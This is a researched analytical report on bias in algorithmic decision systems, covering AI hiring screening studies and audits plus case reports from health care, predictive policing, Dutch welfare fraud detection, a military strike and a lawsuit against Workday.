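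According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), 90% of US employers screen applicants with AI. In the paper it summarises, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the same researchers (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) wrote that over 90% rely on "hiring algorithms", citing a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and Accenture. That report found that more than 90% of employers use an automated system to filter or rank candidates, as quoted in American City & County's *Recruiting ‘hidden workers’ can help public administrators fill vacancies, improve productivity*. This description would include a program that discards every application without a driving licence, even though such a program learns nothing from data.

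Kaya and Bogers write that 99% of Fortune 500 companies reportedly use algorithms and AI in hiring. Their source is a report on applicant tracking systems, the software that stores and sorts applications, so the figure may originally have been the share of companies that use this software.

Official surveys of AI use give much lower figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the survey asked about 15 functions, including human resources. IT was the third most common, named by 41% of the firms that used AI. Human resources wasn't in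 the top three, so at most 41% of the 18%, or about 7% of all firms, used AI for it.

That estimate could be too low, because some firms may not know that their recruitment software uses AI, and only about 10% of the businesses approached took part. It also understates how often applicants encounter such software, since large firms hire more people and use more AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, had more than 60% of the Fortune 100 as customers by May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

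Surveys about hiring work find more AI use, though not always for screening. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 36% of 1,725 respondents used AI for human resources at least weekly and 26% never did. About 79% reported using applicant tracking systems at least rarely. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), a German survey, just over 20% of respondents said their departments used no AI tools, but the uses others reported included tasks other than screening, such as writing job advertisements. In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises used AI for any business purpose, from 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). AI screening is probably common among the largest employers, but none of these surveys supports the claim that 90% of US employers use it.

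### One vendor's models

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most of these employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a client, pymetrics collected game results from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the same role. It trained the model to distinguish these employees from random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. A typical position attracted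 about 2,400 applications, so an employer was unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

The models therefore learned to find people who played like current staff. Whether those people would do the job well depends on how the employer chose its examples and on whether the games predict performance. If past hiring had favoured a group that tended to play differently, a model could learn to favour that group without receiving data on anyone's race. These models also received no names, unlike the language models in résumé tests. The company tried to remove group differences from each model, and outside researchers whom it funded confirmed that it had done so when training seven models.

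Bommasani and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with the racial makeup of the employees used as examples. Their results can show that groups fared differently, but not whether the models reflected a pattern in the training data, amplified it or introduced a new one.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

US employment guidelines judge a selection process by its impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the most-selected group's selection rate

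A ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact if the gap is also too large to be explained by chance. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the rate for Black applicants to the rate for White applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above 0.8. The company's own researchers pooled the data in this way and found no adverse impact.

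But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and a pooled ratio can conceal a large gap in one job. Suppose a vendor screens for two positions:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 1.0 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both together | 170 of 300 (57%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 1.0 |

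The finance model has severe adverse impact, but the pooled figures show perfect equality because more of the Black applicants chose the warehouse job, where the model recommends most people. Stanford HAI notes that pooling can also hide opposite biases that cancel out. Strong opposite biases were rare in the pymetrics records, where only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. In the pooled figures, many positions with small gaps outweighed the ones with large gaps.

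When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found:

| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Share of the group's applications that would have needed a different result to close the gap | 7.45% | 3.75% |

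The last row measures the harm better than the second row, which news reports usually quote. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed. The second row doesn't mean that the models wrongly rejected a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because many of the applications to those positions succeeded.

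Some of the hundreds of positions tested would show a large gap by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction, which reduced the number with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. The disparity is too widespread to be due to chance, but its exact size is less certain because about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers think they underestimated the problem, since they had to leave out positions with too few applicants of known race. But people who state their race might fare differently from those who don't. The US standard is also only a benchmark for many of these jobs, because pymetrics had clients worldwide and London was the most common city among applicants.

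Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### Would human screeners have done worse?

The study can't show that the tools "increase racial bias", as claimed in Stanford HAI's summary, because no human recruiter screened the same applicants for comparison. A recruiter reading 2,400 applications might have produced a smaller gap or a much larger one. The study also has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and no record of whom employers hired.

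The closest available comparison is an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent invented applications to large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that it found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That is lower than the 10.62% in the pymetrics records, but the two figures measure different things. The invented applicants were equally qualified, whereas real applicants can differ in ways that matter for the job. Adverse impact is therefore a reason to investigate, but under US law it doesn't by itself prove that the employer acted illegally.

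Earlier research on human and algorithmic screening also has mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people using such recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone.

### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also examined outcomes for people who applied to several employers that use the same vendor. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. The evidence for shorter searches is much stronger. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected a random 41.8% of its applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The researchers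 calculated a more exact baseline from the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied to, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications.

Occasionally two employers used the same model, so a person who applied to both got the same score. More often the models differed but used much of the same data, because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect every application the person made through pymetrics during that time.

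However, repeated rejection could also occur because some applicants are less suitable than others. Careful recruiters at ten unrelated firms would often turn down the same weak candidate. Without a measure of applicants' ability, researchers can't use the records to distinguish these rejections from ones caused by an error that the models share.

Bommasani and colleagues try to address the problem by using data from Kline, Rose and Walters, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. They suggest that the extra rejections in their own data may come from centralised screening. This comparison is weak because Kline and colleagues wrote their invented résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would lead employers to agree. Each "applicant" in the reanalysis was also a group of different résumés that shared a name and certain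 other details. Such data would likely show independent results whether or not real employers tend to reject the same people.

The researchers then had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through nearly all its models, which would be impossible with human recruiters. This produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person received at least 52 recommendations, so everyone in the sample was acceptable to at least one of the vendor's clients. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited them to positions linked by shared applicants to the jobs they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

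### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same model or vendor for the same kind of decision. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crops if every farmer plants the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even without an unusual failure.

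Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from a pool with one outstanding candidate and many ordinary ones. Each firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first half the time. Both firms can also buy the same algorithm, which ranks that candidate first 70% of the time and otherwise puts them far down the list. The recruiters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the algorithm's. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm's chance of getting the outstanding candidate is then:

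| The firm uses | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Its own recruiters | 32.5% | 37.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The outstanding candidate then gets a job 70% of the time, because if one firm misses the candidate, so does the other. If both firms had kept their recruiters, the figure would have been 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), because one firm would sometimes notice a candidate the other had missed.

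Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a general version of this result for two firms. However accurate the recruiters are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would be better off without it. The proof assumes that a firm benefits when its rival ranks candidates less accurately. It also assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The harm occurs only if the algorithm's advantage is modest, which in the example means that it finds the outstanding candidate between 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, the firms are better off sharing the algorithm.

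Different models can fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, compared how often several models all failed the same person with how often this would happen if their failures were independent. Training the models on the same data reliably raised the rate of shared failures. Building them on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. Employers that buy from different vendors may therefore reject the same people if the vendors trained their models on the same data.

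### Replies to the critics of monoculture

Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than many critics suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mainly disputes the fear that a shared algorithm will shut people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms rank applicants. If two firms with one opening each both rank three candidates in the order A, B, C, the first hires A and the second hires B. B still gets a job after being turned down by the first firm, because A is no longer available to the second. One candidate is left without a job, as would happen if the firms used different algorithms.

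A variety of algorithms doesn't guarantee that people take turns being left out, either. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is still unemployed.

A single algorithm with an extreme bias against some group could exclude everyone in that group. Many different algorithms would be less likely to do so. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that, in their model, if no algorithm has such a bias, a single shared algorithm can't exclude an entire group, while a mix of algorithms still could by chance. They add that discrimination is easier to detect when one algorithm makes all the decisions. The pymetrics study supports this, since researchers could rerun hundreds of models on the same people.

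The reply about the number of jobs is sound, but it leaves open whether the same people lose out for longer. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent work, and they describe a system based only on unchangeable traits as a caricature. The pymetrics system was closer to that caricature than they suggest, because it reused old game results and measured traits that a new qualification would probably not change. The records don't show how long rejected applicants stayed out of work, so researchers can't use them to determine how much this mattered.

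In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan, firms with independent estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best with a shared algorithm that averaged all the independent estimates. A monoculture can therefore be more accurate than a mixture of algorithms if it combines many sources of information, although collecting them may cost too much in practice.

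They find perhaps most compelling the objection that a monoculture may stop learning about people it has underrated. If the first few candidates from an unfamiliar background do badly, a system that always picks the apparent best will stop choosing such candidates and never correct its mistake. With several separate systems, some are likely to get better early results from these candidates. In their simulations, separate groups of decision-makers together identified the better of two options more often than one group that shared all its information. The language models in the hiring game with invented groups behaved like a system that always picks the apparent best when they kept repeating early successes.

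### Recruiters with and without recommendations

The pymetrics records end with the model's recommendation. Kaya and Bogers could also follow what recruiters did after a recommendation at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, the system has first shown them 100 candidates chosen by an AI model. They can look through this list or skip it and start searching.

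The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. It divides the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a result of 1 means equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.70 |
| People contacted when the recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when the recruiter used the list | 0.85 |
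| – of these, people from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

(The AI's "top recommendations" are as many of its highest-ranked candidates as the recruiter contacted for that job.)

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters were fairer than the AI and that the two together were fairest. The evidence for the first conclusion is good, because it also holds when comparing the same jobs. In jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. The ratio improved even though the system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

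The second conclusion is much less certain, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The jobs where they used it seem to have differed from the jobs where they didn't. The AI's full lists of 100 had a ratio of 0.66 for the jobs where recruiters used them and 0.64 overall, which implies about 0.61 for the rest. The same model produced both sets of lists, yet this gap of about 0.05 is slightly larger than the gap of 0.04 between recruiters with and without its help. The difference in jobs could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit of combining people and AI.

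A ratio below 1 can occur without bias because the measure compares selected candidates with everyone in the database. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every applicant equally. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing the people contacted with CVs from the same field. Women were still underrepresented in 85% of the 87 fields, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women.

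The AI may have learned its preference from the past choices of Jobindex's recruiters. It was trained on the responses of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, and until September 2021 recruiters could see names and photographs. If their choices were biased then, the selection of candidates the model learned from was biased too. Kaya and Bogers offer this only as a possible explanation. It would be a real example of an organisation's decisions becoming training data. However, nobody retrained the model during the 27 months of the study, so the records can't show whether the bias would grow with repeated retraining.

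Random assignment avoids the problem of recruiters choosing when to use AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every case. AI interviews raised the number of job offers by 12% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

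This is the strongest evidence here that AI in hiring can help both applicants and employers. It also shows that the effects depend heavily on which part of the process the AI takes over. The AI collected information and people made the judgments, so the result is not evidence that automated scoring is accurate or fair.

### What a bias audit would have to measure

Some laws now require checks on hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires independent bias audits, and the EU's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk by default. A 2025 US executive order has put the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule under scrutiny, so the rule's future in the United States is uncertain.

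New York's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor combined data from several employers. Its worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating impact ratios, which Bommasani and colleagues found can hide adverse impact. In the invented example, such an audit would report a ratio of 1.0 and miss the finance model. Research that Bommasani and colleagues cite also found that employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them.

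Bommasani and colleagues recommend auditing each position separately. That would have exposed the problem at pymetrics, but it works less well for small employers. If software recommends 7 of 20 Black applicants and 10 of 20 White applicants, the ratio of selection rates is 0.7, but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. An auditor could compare groups within each position and then average the gaps over many similar positions, which gives a large sample without mixing warehouse jobs with finance jobs.

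Auditors also need to know applicants' race and gender. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from taking it into account, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names. A company can hide such information from recruiters and still store it separately for auditors.

Testing the software alone may give a misleading picture of the employer's decisions. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted a more gender-balanced group than the AI recommended, but in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people mostly reproduced the AI's bias. An audit would therefore have to compare groups after the software's recommendation and again after the human decision.

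An employer can't tell from its own records whether the people it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else they apply. Only the vendor, or someone with access to its data, can see that. The company behind the pymetrics records shared them voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

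## Case reports from health care, policing, welfare and war

Hiring records cover many ordinary decisions but seldom show why a particular person was rejected. A case report can trace one failure from the faulty data to the official who acted on it and the people it hurt. It can't show how common such failures are, and it rarely shows what the institution would have done without the software.

### Health care: predicting cost instead of illness

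Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use software to decide who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used program at an academic medical centre. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that figure as a measure of illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores, and fewer of them were offered help.

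The best-known result, an increase from 17.7% to 46.5% in Black patients' share of those receiving extra support, comes from a simulation in which sicker Black patients took the places of healthier White ones until both groups faced the same standard of illness. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* wrongly attributes the increase to replacing cost as the target. Changing the target had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict active chronic conditions.

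More representative data would not have fixed the program. Suppose two patients are equally ill and each needs $10,000 worth of care next year. The first gets all of it, but the second has worse insurance and gets only $7,000 worth. A perfect model of cost would predict those amounts. If the cut-off for extra help is $8,000, only the first patient qualifies. The second, still getting 70% of the care they need, would have to need about $11,400 worth to reach the cut-off. Adding records from more patients like the second would only reinforce the $7,000 prediction. LeCun's remedy of equalising how often each category appears would fail for the same reason.

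Such a model reflects a real pattern in the spending data without amplifying it, but it creates a gap between patients who are equally ill. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this "label bias" and tells developers to check whether the quantity they predict is a fair stand-in for the one they care about. The usual tests don't check this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the program would have passed a conventional evaluation, because cost is easy to measure and a reliable guide to how much care people use.

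Finding the fault required a separate measure of illness, which may itself be imperfect. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded conditions as well as lower costs, so a model that predicts recorded conditions could still underestimate their needs.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate, but notes that their findings cover one algorithm at one centre. According to the bias checklist, algorithms of this kind affect tens of millions of patients. It is therefore important to check the choice of target elsewhere, though the gap could be much larger or smaller at other hospitals.

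### Policing: patrols that follow earlier patrols

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will happen and sent patrols there. The software's data come partly from crimes that residents report and partly from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so a prediction affects the data used for the next one.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball represents one in district B. Every day the police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. Ideally, each district's share of the patrols would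 match its share of the crime.

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but past patrols recorded six crimes in A and four in B. A then gets 60% of the patrols. The next recorded crime will be in A with a probability of 0.6, which makes A's share 7/11, or in B with a probability of 0.4, which makes it 6/11. On average, A's new share is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

In the long run the share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, which has an average of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the records had started at 600 and 400, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points. A department with more historical data would therefore tend to stay closer to its original imbalance. On average this loop neither corrects nor amplifies the imbalance, although the imbalance can grow or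 shrink in any one city.

The loop does amplify real differences. If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, Ensign and colleagues prove that the second district eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is 11/21, or 52%. This can take a very long time, however. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and chance is ignored, the second district gets two-thirds of the patrols only after about 300,000 recorded crimes, which would take thousands of years at one visit a day.

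The effect is much faster when districts differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each round. One district started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, although estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, respectively. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending nearly every patrol to the first district.

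Crimes that residents report don't depend on where patrols go, so they weaken the loop. The last column of this table applies the formula of Ensign and colleagues to a system that gives reports and discoveries equal weight:

| Districts compared | Busier district's fair share of patrols | Long-run share using discoveries only | Long-run share with reports included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime found on 10% and 11% of visits | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
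| Oakland's two districts with the most records | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Oakland's top district and the one with 7 records | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

On these figures, using residents' crime reports removes most of the problem. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that they don't. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, and found that it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports.

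One proposed correction is to discard a larger share of patrol officers' crime records from places that get more patrols. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 go to B, and officers find crime on 10% of visits to either. On average, they will record nine crimes in A and one in B. The department then discards each record from A with a probability of 90% and each record from B with a probability of 10%, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each. The department can do this without access to the software's internal workings. In simulated years of PredPol, the correction brought patrols close to their fair shares on average, though individual runs still varied a lot.

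There is much less evidence from real patrols. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between patrols directed by an algorithm and patrols directed by human analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The analysts also worked from police records, so the trial can't rule out a bias that both methods shared, or one that builds up over years. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Such a feedback loop is mathematically possible, but nobody has shown how much of any city's pattern of policing it explains.

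### Welfare: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Some families fell into debt or lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made the case famous as an example of algorithmic discrimination, though it describes the algorithm as a small but important part of the scandal.

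The algorithm was a "risk classification model" that the benefits office ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019. Its developers had compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. The model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest totals. They weren't told why an application had scored highly.

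One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a letter from the state secretary for finance to parliament, identified a second factor linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number. This indicated how long they had lived in the country. Lacking Dutch citizenship never triggered a review by itself, but people who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch citizenship were overrepresented among those the model selected.

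Officials made every decision about whether to pay. Until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly and could stop and reclaim a benefit if a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Debts could reach tens of thousands of euros. According to Amnesty International, parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were automatically recorded as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. Officials also used nationality independently of the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

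The model's data had a fault similar to the one in the health care program. Applications counted as "incorrect" if officials had rejected them under these strict rules, so a missing signature could count as an error. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the benefits office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The rules also make the model's apparent success hard to interpret. Officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the cases it selected, but they might have found a reason to do so in many other applications.

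The figures come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of what happened to the people the model selected. The model selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Of the more than 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 were later officially recognised as victims of the scandal. The government had compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so the model had selected fewer than three in ten of the victims. It may have affected others indirectly, because the benefits office also passed the model's scores to teams that investigated suspected fraud.

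To find out whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly, the study compared 600 of its childcare cases with 600 that the office had checked mainly because the benefit was large:

| Childcare cases | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Official phoned the applicant or a third party | 16% | 13% |
| Reminder sent after an incomplete or missing reply | 32% | 7% |
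| Applicant marked for manual checks in future | 39% | 31% |
| Applicant later recognised as a victim | 29% | 29% |

(The last row leaves out 100 cases in each group that the researchers chose because the applicants were recognised victims.)

The study concludes that there is no sign that officials treated the cases the model selected more harshly. This is good evidence that officials were harsh however a case reached them, but it doesn't show that the model was harmless. For each outcome, the researchers deliberately took the same number of cases from both groups, such as 100 in which officials had stopped the benefit, so they couldn't test whether people the model selected were more likely to lose their benefits. The comparison cases also weren't fully independent of the model, because the office had used some of the same prepared data to choose them. The model's selections still determined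 who faced a harsh system in the first place.

The third row of the table shows a small feedback loop. Once an official had marked a person for manual checks, every later application or change went to an official automatically, whatever its risk. People selected by the model were marked this way more often, although officials seldom asked them for new evidence afterwards.

The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and the benefits office abandoned the model that month. The office has since deleted the marks that were more than a year old. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for compensating families at nearly €12 billion and reports hopes of finishing by the end of 2027. In the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*,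 Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a court ruling published that November holding the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

Changing the model alone would not have prevented most of this harm. A fair lottery would have spread the reviews more evenly across nationalities, but parents would still have faced ruinous demands over small mistakes. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and that these appear to flag some groups disproportionately.

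### War: the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The data fault was an outdated record, according to US officials' statements to the American press, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV summarised in a September 2026 report published on the news portal ifeng. US intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

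US Central Command, which directed the operation, used Palantir's Maven, a system that combines battlefield intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Officials said that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, these staff expected a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

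It is unclear how much any AI model contributed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target, but also quotes David Petraeus, a retired US general, who believes that a person made the final decision. If Maven did recommend the school, it may have reflected an error by passing on a false record from its context, which could happen without the model being biased or faulty.

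Some headlines overstate the evidence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, mentions only AI in its headline but also lists outdated images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts among the causes that officials gave Bloomberg. Most of these accounts seem to be based on that one investigation, so repetition across outlets adds little confirmation.

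The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has kept them from the public. It began an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported this demand in July. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

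Without Maven, the main database would still have listed the school as a military site. Analysts with more time might have looked at recent images and noticed the football pitch, or they might have trusted the same record. Experiments on over-reliance make it plausible that staff checked less because they had the software, but those experiments can't show whether that happened in this case.

### Suing the supplier

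The leading US case on AI in hiring may decide whether applicants can hold a software supplier responsible for employers' decisions. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software. Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and alleges that Workday's algorithm discriminated on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

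In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with similar age discrimination claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse permission for broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined.

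The dispute covers three features. One compares résumés with job advertisements, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

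Workday's point about configuration has some merit, because adverse impact can differ greatly between positions, as it did in the pymetrics records. But a group case could matter to applicants, who can hardly afford to find out on their own whether the same software has rejected them elsewhere.

The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. A judge has let claims under California law proceed because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The hearing on breaking up the age group is set for March 9, 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Whatever the court decides about suppliers, employers in Connecticut can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims, under a state law that Mills reports has been in force since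 October 2026.

### Europe's rules on data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and public benefits. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also examine the data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

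The health care program's fault lay in what it predicted, so a requirement for representative data would not have exposed it. But Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. A developer who had to write down "cost measures need" would have been more likely to notice the problem, provided that someone then tested the assumption against patients' actual health.

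These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring and benefits. Since February 2025 the Act has banned using only a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime, but this ban doesn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a European army's version of Maven.

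Existing laws that aren't specific to AI can address some of these faults. The Dutch regulator used privacy law to act against the benefits model. By then, the model had been selecting people for review for more than six years.
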